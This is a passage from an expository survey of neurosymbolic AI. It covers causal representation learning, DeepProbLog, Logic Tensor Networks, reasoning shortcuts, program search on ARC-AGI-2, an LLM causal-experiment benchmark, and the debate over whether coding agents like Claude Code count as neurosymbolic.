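If the model had equally good ideas in every condition but completed long proofs only with Lean, Infinite Faculty would be right about the source of the ideas and Marcus would be right about the need for symbols. If the ideas also got worse without Lean, then Lean would be guiding the search by ruling out false leads early, as well as checking proofs.

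Taking Lean away during the test would not remove all its influence, because a model may have learned from machine-checked proofs in training. A complete experiment would also need a model trained without them, which would be expensive.

No one seems to have run this comparison on research mathematics. The olympiad results of 2024 and 2025 come close, but the model changed as well as the tools. Usmanova and colleagues' puzzles are a small-scale version, and they fit poorly with Infinite Faculty because the symbolic program provided the direction that the essay attributes to intuition. The program could do this because a grid puzzle has a short list of open questions, which can be ranked by counting the options left, but nobody knows how to write a similar program for choosing the next idea in number theory.

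### Program search on ARC-AGI-2

In mathematics, a proof that passes the check is correct. In ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles from 2025, the check is exact but incomplete, because a rule can fit every example and still be wrong. Each puzzle has two to six pairs of coloured grids, in which a hidden rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second. The solver has to find the rule and apply it to a new grid. Every puzzle has a different rule, often a combination of two or more, and the designers removed the puzzles that brute force could solve. Most people can solve most of the puzzles, with a median time of 2.3 minutes.

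In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger tackle these puzzles with AlexNot, a system with no neural network. AlexNot looks for a short program that reproduces the examples. It varies candidate programs and keeps the best, much as evolution does. Hand-written detectors for patterns such as movement, counting and sameness guide the search.

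Testing a program on the examples is easy, but a program that passes can still be wrong. If the largest shape in every example is also the leftmost, "colour the largest shape blue" and "colour the leftmost shape blue" both fit, but they may give different results on the new grid. AlexNot therefore ranks programs by how well they compress the data, trading off errors against program length. This assumes that simple rules are more likely to be the intended ones, which the puzzle doesn't guarantee.

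AlexNot solves 13.33% of the public evaluation puzzles. That is low, but Case and Danger point out that it is on a par with the top three entries in the 2025 contest. Each puzzle takes 30 seconds on one processor and costs $0.000035, over 5,000 times less than those entries. They then combined AlexNot with NVARC, the neural system that won the contest, and the combined system scored 31.53% on the contest's leaderboard. NVARC had won with about 24%, but on a different set of puzzles, so the size of the gain is uncertain. Some gain is plausible, because two systems that work so differently should fail on different puzzles.

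Contest entries must run on limited hardware, and far larger neural systems do much better. Google reported 84.6% for Gemini 3 Deep Think in February 2026. So symbolic search is not the most accurate way to solve these puzzles, and Case and Danger do not recommend a return to purely symbolic AI. Their result shows that a few hand-written ideas and an efficient search can match some trained networks at a tiny fraction of the cost and produce answers as programs that a person can read. However, somebody had to know in advance which ideas the puzzles would use. ARC-AGI-2 makes this unusually easy, because its designers restricted the rules to concepts that nearly everyone shares.

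## Causal learning and the need for variables

To predict the result of an action, a system that reasons about cause and effect has to start with a list of variables, the things that the action can change. In a symbolic system, a person writes this list. A network that receives images starts without one, and it is unclear how it could learn one.

### Seeing and doing

A *structural causal model* consists of named variables with one equation for each. Schölkopf, Locatello and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Causal Representation Learning*, write the equation for variable *i* as

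Xᵢ := fᵢ(PAᵢ, Uᵢ)

where PAᵢ stands for the variable's direct causes, or "parents", and Uᵢ is a random term for everything the model leaves out. The sign := means that the right side determines the left and not the other way round. An *intervention* replaces one equation and leaves the others as they were.

Suppose it rains on 30% of days, and Ann opens her umbrella on 90% of rainy days and 10% of dry days. In 100 days, her umbrella is open on 27 rainy days and 7 dry ones, so a neighbour who sees it open can infer that the chance of rain is 27/34, or 79%. But if the neighbour persuades Ann to open it every day, he replaces the equation for her umbrella with "always open", and the chance of rain is still 30%.

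We could also describe Ann's habits in reverse. Her umbrella is open on 34% of days, and it rains on 79% of those days and 5% of the others. This description fits the observations equally well, but as a causal model it would imply that opening umbrellas causes rain.

Logical rules have the same weakness. The rule "if it is raining, the umbrella is open" lets us infer that it is not raining if the umbrella is closed, but closing the umbrella does not stop the rain. Schölkopf and colleagues conclude that neither Boolean logic nor probability can fully describe causation without the notion of an intervention. Building symbols into a system therefore does not by itself make those symbols causal.

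We can also use the equations to answer *counterfactual* questions, which ask what would have happened in a particular case. Let U be a number between 0 and 1, drawn at random each day. Suppose Ann opens her umbrella on rainy days when U is below 0.9. On dry days, she might open it when U is below 0.1, or she might open it when U is *above* 0.9. Both versions give the same percentages, and we could not tell them apart even by experimenting on the weather. But if it is raining and her umbrella is open, the chance that it would have been open in dry weather is one in nine under the first version and zero under the second.

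A causal model looks symbolic. Its variables are discrete and named, each equation works for any values of its inputs, and a user can change one expression and rerun the rest, much as Newell and Simon required. But the equations can take any form, including neural networks, as long as the model is divided into separate variables and mechanisms.

### Pixels are not the variables

The sentence "If I drop the ball, it will fall on the ground" makes a strong prediction from very few variables. Goyal and Bengio (2020) point out in *Inductive Biases for Deep Learning of Higher-Level Cognition* that no comparable rule predicts one pixel of an image from three others. Schölkopf and colleagues make a related point about a robot finger that moves and makes a cube fall. Only the positions of the finger and the cube change, but many pixels change as a result, and a shift of the camera can change all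 of them. No ordinary action in the scene corresponds to editing a single pixel.

Single activations make poor causal variables in a distributed code, because setting one unit to a new value changes several represented features at once. Researchers who patch activations to alter a network's answer must first find the combination of units that represents the variable they want to change.

This is a good argument against treating raw coordinates as causal variables, but not against distributed codes as such, since a network can replace one word in a tensor product code without changing the rest of the sentence.

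Most research on causality assumes that someone has already supplied the variables, just as classical AI assumed that someone had supplied the symbols. Typing the words "finger" and "cube" into a program doesn't help it find either one in an image. There is also no single correct list of variables. A hand can be represented as one variable or as five, one for each finger, and Schölkopf and colleagues say that the right level of detail depends on the task and on which interventions are possible. They call the problem of finding such variables in raw data *causal representation learning*.

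### What a change in the weather reveals

Bengio, Deleu and colleagues (2019), in *A Meta-Transfer Objective for Learning to Disentangle Causal Mechanisms*, start with an easier problem, in which the learner already has two variables and must work out which causes the other. They propose that the right model needs less correction when something changes. If Ann moves to a town where it rains on 60% of days and keeps her habits, the two descriptions of her behaviour change as follows.

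| Model | Number stored | Old town | New town |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rain causes umbrella | Rain | 30% | 60% |
| | Umbrella open if raining | 90% | 90% |
| | Umbrella open if dry | 10% | 10% |
| Umbrella causes rain | Umbrella open | 34% | 58% |
| | Rain if open | 79% | 93% |
| | Rain if closed | 5% | 14% |

The right model has to relearn one number and the wrong one has to relearn three. This gap grows quickly with the number of values. If X causes Y and each has 10 possible values, the distribution of X contains 9 free numbers, since the tenth follows from the rest. The table of Y given X has ten rows of 9 free numbers, or 90 in total. When only the distribution of X changes, the right model adjusts 9 numbers and the wrong one up to 9 + 90 = 99. Fewer numbers generally take fewer examples to learn, so the speed of adaptation indicates the causal direction.

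Bengio and colleagues tested this with 100 starting distributions and 100 changes to each, or 10,000 runs. The model with the right causal direction adapted faster. The gap was largest during the first 10 to 20 examples and eventually vanished, because either model can fit the changed distribution with enough data. They then built a learner that initially assigned equal probability to both directions and updated those probabilities after each short episode of adaptation. The probability of the right direction reached nearly 100% within 500 episodes, although the learner had no information about which variable had changed.

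How well the method works depends on what changes. If Ann's habits changed but the weather stayed the same, the corresponding figures for ten-valued variables would be 90 and 99, which is hardly an advantage. Measuring adaptation also takes time, and *Efficiently Disentangle Causal Representations* (2022) uses the models' loss on the new data instead.

Bengio and colleagues also tried a small case in which the learner did not receive the variables. Instead, it received two numbers that were rotated mixtures of the cause and the effect, and had to learn the angle that would undo the rotation. Training it to adapt quickly led it to a correct angle. However, this learner, which Bengio and colleagues call the simplest possible encoder, had only one number to find, while finding objects in an image involves millions of weights.

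### Learned variables with symbolic habits

Goyal and Bengio place this work in a broader programme for what they call higher-level cognition, the slow, conscious thinking that people can put into words. They want networks to learn their own variables, but with several built-in preferences for what these should be like.

The variables should be few and roughly correspond to things that have names. Each piece of knowledge should link only a handful of them. When several balls are bouncing around, for example, each follows its own path, and a model needs to relate two balls only when they collide. Changes should also start in one place, so that a person could explain them in a sentence. Knowledge should be reusable, so that "If John is hungry, he looks for food" is one case of a rule that applies to any hungry person.

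Goyal and Bengio acknowledge that this last preference comes from classical symbolic AI. They suggest that attention already gives networks a form of variable binding, because a key can work like a variable's name and type while the value holds its content. But they do not want to write the rules by hand, and they expect most knowledge to remain intuitive and hard to put into words. Bengio defended a similar position in his 2019 debate with Marcus.

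Schölkopf and colleagues rely on the same idea of local change, which they call the *sparse mechanism shift* hypothesis. Weather stations in Austria and Switzerland stand at different altitudes, so their temperatures differ, but altitude affects temperature in nearly the same way in both countries. A model that stores the effect of altitude separately can use what it learned in one country in the other. In the design they sketch for images, one network turns an image into a few hidden numbers, structural equations turn these into causal variables, and another network turns the variables back into an image.

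Both programmes build in assumptions and leave the variables to be learned. Goyal and Bengio describe such assumptions as "training data in disguise", which implies that more data can sometimes replace them. For example, Li and Webb's perceptron learned variable binding from varied data without an attention mechanism. Goyal and Bengio admit that combining all their preferences in one efficient system is an open problem.

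### Why watching is not enough

The main obstacle is that different sets of variables can explain the same observations perfectly. Suppose that images show a ball whose brightness and size vary independently, each following a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve) with an average of 0 and a spread of 1 on some suitable scale. Now define two other numbers:

u = (brightness + size) / √2
v = (brightness − size) / √2

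The variables *u* and *v* are also independent, with the same bell curves. A plot of brightness against size is a round cloud of points, and switching to *u* and *v* only rotates it by 45 degrees. A network that stores *u* and *v* can therefore produce the same images, equally often, as one that stores brightness and size. But changing *u* alone makes the ball both brighter and larger, so it doesn't describe what happens when someone dims the lamp.

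*Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models* (Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti, 2023) gives an intuitive reason for this. Means and covariances determine a Gaussian distribution. With ten factors and ten measurements, the learner has to find 100 mixing weights, but the variances and covariances supply only 55 equations. The same difficulty arises in finding the direction of cause and effect. If two variables are Gaussian and linearly related, a model with either one as the cause fits equally well.

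Other distributions can help. If brightness and size were each equally likely to fall anywhere within fixed limits, the cloud would be a square, and rotating it would produce a diamond whose slanted edges show that the new numbers depend on each other. *Independent component analysis* uses such clues to recover linearly mixed factors, though not their order or scale. *Towards Interpretable Deep Generative Models via Causal Representation Learning* (2025) notes that the method fails if as few as two factors are Gaussian. According to *Foundations of Independent Component Analysis* (2026), the same mathematics underlies LiNGAM, a method for finding causal direction.

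Images depend nonlinearly on the things in them. *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2018) proves that for any set of independent continuous factors, there are infinitely many other sets that thoroughly mix those factors but have the same distribution. One way to construct such a set is to stretch each factor until it is Gaussian, rotate the result and then undo the stretching. A learner that only observes images has no basis for choosing among these sets without further assumptions.

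The theorem would matter little if common training methods happened to favour the right variables. Locatello and colleagues tested this by training more than 12,000 networks with six methods on seven image datasets. The random starting weights and the training settings seemed to matter more than the choice of method. Some networks separated the factors well, but the researchers found no reliable way to identify those networks without labels.

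### Information that breaks the tie

Brightness and size become distinguishable if someone dims the lamp. Only one number changes in the original code, but both *u* and *v* change in the rotated one, so a learner that prefers local changes will choose the original. *Concept Modulation Models* (2026) surveys several kinds of added information that researchers use in this way. For the ball, they might look like this:

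| Added information | Example |
|---|---|
| Interventions or several environments | Images from a room with a dimmer lamp |
| Before-and-after pairs | The same ball just before and just after the lamp dims |
| Time | A video in which brightness changes faster than size |
| Several views | A camera and a light meter, which share only brightness |

The resulting proofs can be quite general. Buchholz and colleagues, for example, prove that the variables can be recovered from interventions on one variable at a time, even if an almost arbitrary nonlinear process turns the variables into images and it is unknown which variable each intervention affects. They assume that the variables influence each other linearly and with Gaussian noise. "Recovered" here means that each learned number matches one true variable, in an unknown order and on an unknown scale, which *A Dialogue between Causal and Traditional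 Representation Learning* (2026) describes as the simplest case.

*Block Disentanglement in CRL* (Acartürk, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2026) lists several assumptions behind the strongest general results. Each intervention must affect exactly one variable and cut it off from its usual causes. Interventions must come in matched pairs that differ enough from each other. The samples must be independent, and the learner must know how many variables there are. A video of a robot can easily violate several of these assumptions at once.

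Acartürk and colleagues therefore prove a weaker result, that a learner can separate a *block* of variables from all the others even if interventions affect several variables at a time. The block must include all the direct causes of its members, and the interventions together must be varied enough to cover it. The learner might then have a group of numbers that together describe the pose of a robot arm, with no single number for the elbow. Those numbers would be useful for tracking the arm, but not for working out how to move only the elbow. In simulated images of a robot, the method still kept significant information about the block when the researchers broke further assumptions.

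### A light tunnel with known causes

Most tests of causal representation learning methods use artificial data that satisfy the methods' assumptions. *Sanity Checking Causal Representation Learning on a Simple Real-World System* (Gamella, Bing and Runge, 2025) describes a fairer test that uses a real device. A lamp with red, green and blue settings shines through two rotating polarising filters onto a camera. The researchers set the three colours and the two filter angles, so they know the true values a method should recover.

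They chose one method from each of three families. The first, by Buchholz and colleagues, received 60,000 images from six environments. The score below is the average correlation between each learned number and its matching input, where 1 is perfect. The second measure counts wrong links in the causal graph.

| | Real images | Simulated images |
|---|---|---|
| Match with the true inputs | 0.285 | 0.891 |
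| Errors in the causal graph | 7.6 | 2.0 |

The simulated images came from the same inputs but lacked the real tunnel's noise. Gamella and colleagues conclude that the method is very sensitive to noise in how the causes produce the image. Five training runs on the real images also gave five very different graphs.

The second method compares several views. It recovered the colours by comparing the camera with light sensors, but it did not recover the filter angles, even when one view was a sensor that measured the angle almost perfectly. The third method uses time and information about which input changed at each step. It failed on both real and simulated images, so noise cannot be the whole explanation. The cause may lie in how the networks train.

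An ordinary network trained with labels could reliably recover all five inputs, so the images did contain the necessary information. The other methods lacked a way to find the right variables without someone naming them. Gamella and colleagues warn that success in their tunnel would not guarantee success elsewhere, but failure in such a simple setting is a bad sign for methods meant to work on ordinary video.

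### Language models that run experiments

Language models have an advantage here because their training text is full of names people have given to things. If Goyal and Bengio are right that nameable variables are often causal ones, language supplies something close to the labels that the light-tunnel methods lacked. But it may not teach a model how to use them. *Better Think Thrice* (2026) argues that language models struggle with counterfactual questions because they train on records of what happened, not what would have happened otherwise. This argument is less convincing for text than for images, since people also write about experiments, plans and regrets.

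*ACED* (Chen, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) tests whether language models can find causes by experiment. Each problem describes a failing system, such as a greenhouse or a data centre, with about 25 controls. A hidden structural causal model determines the result of every experiment, and the language model has 15 experiments to find a repair. *ACED* assigns the controls' causal roles at random, so general knowledge about greenhouses does not reveal the answer.

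A repair counts as working if it achieves at least 90% of the benefit of the best one the researchers could find. For its answer to be accepted, a model must also give a largely correct account of the causes. On 54 problems, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had 43% of its answers accepted, GPT-6.1 Sol 32% and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 17%, averaged over three runs. The next table shows how far each model got in its first run.

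| Step reached | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.1 Sol | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tested a relevant control by itself | 94% | 91% | 59% |
| Tested it in the helpful direction | 89% | 87% | 44% |
| Tried a repair that works | 50% | 44% | 39% |
| Recommended a repair that works | 50% | 50% | 39% |
| Also explained the causes | 41% | 43% | 17% |

The two GPT models usually found a relevant control but then often missed the right dose or a second control. Opus more often failed earlier, in some cases because the observed correlation pointed the wrong way. This is another form of the umbrella problem, and the remedy is to intervene.

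The models did much better in a separate test that specified which causal effect to estimate. Nine of 17 models scored 96% or higher with at least one version of the software around them. Gemini 3.1 Pro was among the best on that test's harder questions, yet it had under 4% of its repairs accepted. Estimating a specified effect is evidently a different skill from deciding which effects are worth estimating.

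No model repaired more than 6% of the systems with two independent causes. GPT-6 Astra repaired 61% of the systems in which two controls work mainly together, so an inability to combine controls cannot be the whole explanation. Perhaps the models stop looking for the second cause when fixing the first brings a partial improvement, but Chen and colleagues report only that the models rarely recommended fixes for both.

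Some of the failures have more to do with memory than with causation. In the standard test, a model gets only its latest result and its own notes, though it can run code on the stored data. Giving the models the full history raised GPT-6 Astra's acceptance rate from 41% to 56% but did not change GPT-6.1 Sol's.

A short conventional program, which ranks the controls by their correlation with the output and then tests them in turn, found working repairs for 51% of the systems. GPT-6 Astra averaged 53%. The program's task is easier because it keeps all its data in memory and refers to each control by an exact identifier. But it has no understanding of greenhouses and explains the causes poorly, and it too fails when there are two independent causes. Many of the single-cause repairs therefore seem to require orderly testing more than a rich causal model, provided that someone has already listed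 the controls.

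## Hybrid systems and what counts as neurosymbolic

The conventional program that found repairs in *ACED* needed a person to list the controls first. A network can sometimes produce such a list from raw data, for example by finding the objects in a photograph, and an explicit program can then do the reasoning. Neurosymbolic systems divide the work in this way and in several others, but researchers disagree about which of these arrangements count as neurosymbolic.

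### Where the join lies

The usual reference for classifying neurosymbolic systems is a scheme that the computer scientist Henry Kautz presented in 2020. *Neurosymbolic Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) summarises its six types, which Kautz ordered by how mature the integration of neural and symbolic methods is.

| Type | How the parts fit together | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A network takes in symbols and puts out symbols | Any language model |
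| 2 | A symbolic program calls a network | AlphaGo |
| 3 | A network works alongside a symbolic program and passes it results | DeepProbLog |
| 4 | Symbolic rules shape the network's training regime | A network that learns from examples generated by an algebra program |
| 5 | Rules become part of what training tries to achieve | Logic Tensor Networks |
| 6 | Full symbolic reasoning happens inside a network | None, according to Kautz |

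In AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program, a search program explores possible moves, and a neural network suggests which ones to try. D'Avila Garcez and Lamb (2020) note in *Neurosymbolic AI: The 3rd Wave* that some people may doubt that the first type counts as neurosymbolic, since it covers standard deep learning.

Kautz's scheme has no obvious place for a language model that calls a calculator. Scientific American's *Could Symbolic AI Unlock Human-Like Intelligence?* (2025) describes one such system, the Program-Aided Language model, which turns a question into Python code, runs it and puts the result into words. Kautz's own University of Virginia page, *Neurosymbolic Reasoning*, now describes the field as giving language models the ability to use formal reasoning tools. Other researchers have proposed schemes based on different criteria, but none has become standard.

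The stage at which rules are applied matters most to people who rely on a hybrid system. Rules applied only during training influence the network's weights, but the trained network may still break them. A program that applies rules to a network's output will always follow them, but it relies on that output being correct. A calculator gives exact answers, but the language model's output determines when it is called and what it calculates.

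### Learning digits from their sums

Manhaeve, Dumančić and colleagues (2018), in *DeepProbLog*, added networks to ProbLog, a logic programming language in which facts have probabilities. In their first test, the system sees two images of handwritten digits and learns from their sum alone. Nobody tells it which digit either image shows. A person writes the rule for addition:

addition(X, Y, Z) holds if digit(X, A) and digit(Y, B) hold and Z = A + B

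X and Y are the images, A and B are the digits they show, and Z is the sum. The network supplies the probabilities for "digit". Suppose it assigns the first image a probability of 0.8 of being a 3 and 0.2 of being an 8, and the second a probability of 0.9 of being a 5 and 0.1 of being a 0.

| First digit | Second digit | Sum | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5 | 8 | 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 |
| 3 | 0 | 3 | 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08 |
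| 8 | 5 | 13 | 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18 |
| 8 | 0 | 8 | 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02 |

Two of the four readings add up to 8, so the probability that the sum is 8 is 0.72 + 0.02 = 0.74.

If the correct sum is 8, training should raise this number. The program calculated it by adding and multiplying, so backpropagation can work back through the calculation to the digit probabilities. A small increase in the probability that the first image is a 3 raises the probability of the correct sum by 0.9 times as much. For an 8, the factor is only 0.1. The reading 3 + 5 accounts for 0.72/0.74, or 97%, of the probability of the correct sum. Through the rule, the label for the sum therefore provides approximate labels for both digits. For the first image, the training step has exactly the same effect on the network as the label "97% a 3, 3% an 8".

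Manhaeve and colleagues compared DeepProbLog with an ordinary image network that treated the 19 possible sums of two digits as unrelated categories. DeepProbLog learned faster and ended up more accurate. After training on single digits, it could also add three-digit numbers with a small change to the program, which the ordinary network could not do because its categories stop at 18. DeepProbLog was less accurate on the longer numbers because it had to read six digits correctly. At 99% accuracy per digit, it would get about 94% of the sums right.

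In a sorting test, the network learned only whether to swap two neighbouring numbers, and a person wrote the rest of the sorting program. DeepProbLog trained on lists of up to six numbers and sorted lists of 64 perfectly. An earlier system, trained on lists of four for the same task, sorted 21% of the long lists correctly. The addition and sorting results show that a system can generalise well from a small amount of learning when it is given a correct rule. They do not show that a network can discover addition or sorting, because people had already written the part that generalises.

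### Rules as degrees of truth

Badreddine, d'Avila Garcez and colleagues (2020), in *Logic Tensor Networks*, use numbers between 0 and 1 in a different way. A network's output of 0.8 for "this is a cat" means that the statement is 80% true, not that it has an 80% chance of being completely true. Formulas then calculate the truth of a compound statement from the truth of its parts. With the operators that Badreddine and colleagues favour,

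A and B = A × B
A or B = A + B − A × B

In the digit example, "3 and 5, or 8 and 0" has a truth value of 0.72 + 0.02 − 0.0144 = 0.7256, whereas DeepProbLog calculated 0.74. DeepProbLog takes into account that one image cannot show both a 3 and an 8, but the formula for "or" uses only 0.72 and 0.02. The difference is larger for a coin with a 50% chance of heads. "Heads or not heads" gets a truth value of 0.75, although it is certain to be true.

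A rule about everything in a domain needs one truth value for the whole domain. *Neuro-Symbolic Learning for Predictive Process Monitoring via Two-Stage Logic Tensor Networks* (2026) gives the formula for "for all x":

truth = 1 − (average of (1 − uᵢ)ᵖ)^(1/p)

Here uᵢ is the truth of the rule for item *i*, and *p* controls how strict the rule is. Suppose a rule about loan applications is completely true of three applications and 20% true of a fourth. With p = 1, the truth of the whole rule is the ordinary average, 0.8. It falls to 0.6 with p = 2 and to about 0.3 with p = 10, whereas in classical logic one exception would make the rule false.

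All these formulas change smoothly, so training can adjust the weights to make the rules truer. *NeuPSL* (2022) describes this as relaxing logical constraints into a loss function, the quantity that training is meant to reduce. The method needs no separate rule for calculating each answer, and it can use knowledge that is only roughly right. But training can trade one rule off against another, or against fitting the data. Belle and Marcus acknowledge that a network may not satisfy such rules after training.

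The network can also satisfy a rule in an unhelpful way. "If this is a cat, it is an animal" is completely true of any picture that the network does not label a cat, so a network that never recognises cats satisfies the rule.

### A question about a scene

Mao, Gan and colleagues (2019), in *The Neuro-Symbolic Concept Learner*, built a system that learns words such as "red" and "cube" from pictures paired with questions and answers. One question asks whether a red object to the left of a green cube is the same shape as a purple matte object. The system answers it as follows:

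1. A network finds the objects in the picture and computes a vector for each.
2. A second network translates the question into a short program.
3. The program selects the green cube, then the objects to its left, then the red one among them.
4. It separately selects the purple matte object.
5. It compares the shapes of the two selected objects and answers "no", with a probability of 0.98.

To decide whether an object is a cube, the system transforms its vector into a space for shapes and measures how close the result is to a learned vector for "cube". Each selection step gives every object a probability of being selected. As in DeepProbLog, backpropagation can therefore use an error in the answer to correct the vectors for "red" and "cube". It cannot correct the choice of program in the same way, because that choice is discrete. Mao and colleagues instead reward the translating network when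 its program leads to the right answer, and they begin training with easy questions about simple scenes.

They tested the system on CLEVR, a set of computer-generated scenes of cubes, spheres and cylinders with 70,000 training images.

| System | Accuracy with all training images | With 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Concept Learner | 99.2% | 98.9% |
| MAC, a network that uses attention | 98.9% | 67.3% |
| MAC with outlines of the objects | 98.7% | 68.4% |
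| TbD, a network built from modules | 99.1% | 54.2% |

The saving in data is real, but the 10% figure excludes the 4,000 generated images, with boxes marking the objects, on which the system's object detector had already trained. This extra training cannot explain the whole gap, because giving MAC the outlines of the objects raised its accuracy by only about one point. Mao and colleagues credit the programmed operations, which the system does not have to learn from data.

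Later accounts give different figures. *Building Intelligent Agents with Neuro-Symbolic Concepts* (Mao, Tenenbaum and Wu, 2025) puts the lead at 14%, though the 2019 results show a gap of at least 30 percentage points. Mao also told Scientific American that 1% of the data is enough for 92% accuracy, a figure that is not in the 2019 paper's main results.

After training on simple questions and scenes with few objects, the Concept Learner was 98.8% accurate on questions and scenes of any complexity, compared with 91.9% for TbD. However, the network that translates questions had already trained on the full dataset, including the complex questions. The test therefore shows that the visual concepts and programmed operations carry over to bigger scenes, but not that the system can understand sentences more complex than those it was trained on.

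The Concept Learner did about as well on ordinary photographs as the networks it was compared with. Real scenes contain many things that a small vocabulary of shapes, colours and positions does not cover. Mao and colleagues used a standard grammar program to translate the questions about photographs, since their language of operations was designed for the artificial scenes.

### Right answers from wrong concepts

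DeepProbLog and the Concept Learner both learn concepts that nobody labels directly. This works only if the right answers require the right concepts. Exclusive-or, a rule that gives 1 when its two inputs differ and 0 when they match, shows how it can fail. A network that reads two handwritten digits, each 0 or 1, could mistake every 0 for a 1 and every 1 for a 0 and still get every exclusive-or answer right.

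| True digits | Right answer | Digits the network reports | System's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 1, 1 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 1, 0 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0, 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |

The system gets every answer right while misreading every digit. More training data will not help, because the table already covers every possible case. The mistake appears only when someone reuses the digit reader for another task, such as addition, where it gives 0 + 0 = 2.

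Researchers call this a *reasoning shortcut*. *Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning Shortcuts* (2023) shows that DeepProbLog learns shortcuts on an exclusive-or task with three digits, and proves that labels for the final answers are not enough, in general, to identify the right concepts. As in causal representation learning, several sets of concepts can fit the same data equally well. Adding a logical rule excludes some of these sets but does not always leave only one.

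Some rules allow more shortcuts than others. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) considers images of the digits 0 to 3 in pairs that must sum to 3. A network can swap 0 with 3, or 1 with 2, and every pair still sums to 3. One extra example, 0 + 1 = 1, would rule out both swaps. Examples that link the digits in this way are not always enough, because some rules are themselves symmetrical. If a system learns clock times only from the number of hours between them, it can read every clock one hour fast and still get every difference right.

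*Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (2025) describes a more worrying example, a driving system that confuses pedestrians with red lights. Both mean "stop", so the system makes the right decision. But if an engineer reused it in an ambulance that is allowed to pass red lights, it might not stop for pedestrians.

The most direct remedy is to label some of the concepts. A single labelled 0 would expose the swap in the exclusive-or example. The Concept Learner gets similar information from questions like "What is the shape of the red object?", whose answers name a concept. *Right for the Right Reasons* (2025) develops this idea with *prototypes*. The network compares each new input with a handful of labelled examples, which limits the concepts it can use to satisfy the rules.

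Another remedy is to make the network reconstruct the original image from its concepts, which makes it less likely to lump different digits together. This does not help with swapped labels, because they contain the same information as the correct ones. Training one digit reader on several tasks can help more. For example, a reader that must work for both exclusive-or and addition cannot swap 0 and 1.

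Takemura and Inoue (2026), in *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems*, instead change how the network connects to the logic. They put all the rules and constraints into a single matrix, and find that such design choices strongly affect whether shortcuts appear. Changing the design is useful when labels are scarce. But when two sets of concepts fit the rules and answers equally well, a design can only make the right set more likely, so someone still has to check the concepts.

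### What hybrids cost

Symbolic reasoning can also be slow. *REASON* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured six hybrid systems and found that the symbolic and probabilistic steps took between 35% and 64% of the running time. In AlphaGeometry, these steps took 64% of the time but did only 19% of the arithmetic.

The mismatch arises because graphics processors are fast when they perform the same operation on large blocks of numbers, as neural networks require, while logical reasoning follows many branches and fetches scattered data. Wan and colleagues found that matrix multiplication used 97% of the processor's computing capacity and logic used 15%. One hybrid system for filling gaps in a text took over five minutes to complete a single task on a desktop processor.

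Wan and colleagues propose a specialized chip that they estimate would be 12 to 50 times as fast. They also report that small hybrids can match much larger language models, so a hybrid with a slow symbolic step does not necessarily need more computation overall.

The time people spend writing down knowledge by hand may be a bigger drawback. The Cyc project began writing down common-sense knowledge in 1984 and now has more than 25 million statements, such as "people love their children". The roboticist Leslie Kaelbling told Scientific American that turning common sense into mathematics in this way is "almost surely a bad idea", because everyday rules have so many exceptions.

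Language models could in principle write such statements themselves. When Marcus and Cyc's founder, Doug Lenat, asked GPT-3 to translate a sentence about touching a blue object on a certain date into Cyc's language, the result looked right at first, but one line meant that the date was touching the object. Today's models are far better at formal languages, but a reasoning program still can't do anything useful with a bad translation, however sound its logic.

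### Is Claude Code neurosymbolic?

Claude Code is Anthropic's coding agent, a program in which a language model reads files, writes code and runs it. After part of its source code leaked in 2026, Marcus called it neurosymbolic in *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM*. He points to a component 3,167 lines long, with 486 branching points and if-then rules nested 12 levels deep. He thinks Anthropic turned to classical symbolic AI because language models are too erratic for work that has to be exactly right, and that this choice is why Claude Code is so good.

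Critics reply that the component is ordinary software. Every chatbot runs inside conventional code that checks passwords, formats text and blocks certain words. If such code makes a system neurosymbolic, language models have been neurosymbolic from the start, and the leak revealed nothing new. Several programmers also thought a single function of that length showed poor engineering rather than an advance in AI.

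The leak shows that the rules exist, but not how much they contribute. Supporting Marcus's explanation would require running the same model with and without the rules, then comparing the difference with the effect of changing the model. The tools that a coding agent uses are better evidence for his argument. Compilers and tests reject faulty code and report the errors to the model, much as Lean does with a faulty proof. Unlike rules for displaying text, these tools check the substance of the model's work.

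Researchers have not settled what counts as neurosymbolic. *Neurosymbolic AI* (d'Avila Garcez, 2025) defines the field by a cycle in which symbolic knowledge goes into a network, the network learns from data, and an algorithm extracts new symbolic rules from it. Someone can then reason with those rules and put them back into the network. For example, a network that compares towers of blocks might yield the rule that if A is greater than B and B is greater than C, then A is greater than C. That rule would apply to numbers as well as towers.

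D'Avila Garcez says that a network is not neurosymbolic just because it is written in a programming language or has symbols as input and output. He does accept an agent that generates programs and runs them, so Claude Code qualifies on his view, but for a different reason from the one Marcus stresses. The full cycle is much more demanding, and d'Avila Garcez concedes that extracting knowledge from a large language model is daunting and may be impossible.

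He also co-wrote a much broader account with 16 others, *The RAIL Principles for Neurosymbolic AI* (Chiatti, Cochez and colleagues, 2026). It places systems on four scales: how explicitly they reason, what guarantees they offer, how well they exchange knowledge with people, and how they combine knowledge with learning. Under this account, any computer program that a language model uses as a tool can be a symbolic component, and even the "glue code" around networks in industrial products is implicitly neurosymbolic. Belle and Marcus use the phrase "broad church", and leave open whether adding a Python interpreter counts in the same way as adding a *SAT solver*, a program that searches for a way to make a logical formula true.

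### Should people build the symbols?

The computer scientist Richard Sutton gave the best-known argument against hybrids in his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*. As *Scientific American* summarises it, researchers since the 1950s have tried to give computers human insights about the world, but systems that relied on large amounts of data and computing power have repeatedly outperformed these efforts. Sutton still holds this view and told *Nature* that adding a "more manually crafted element is probably a mistake".

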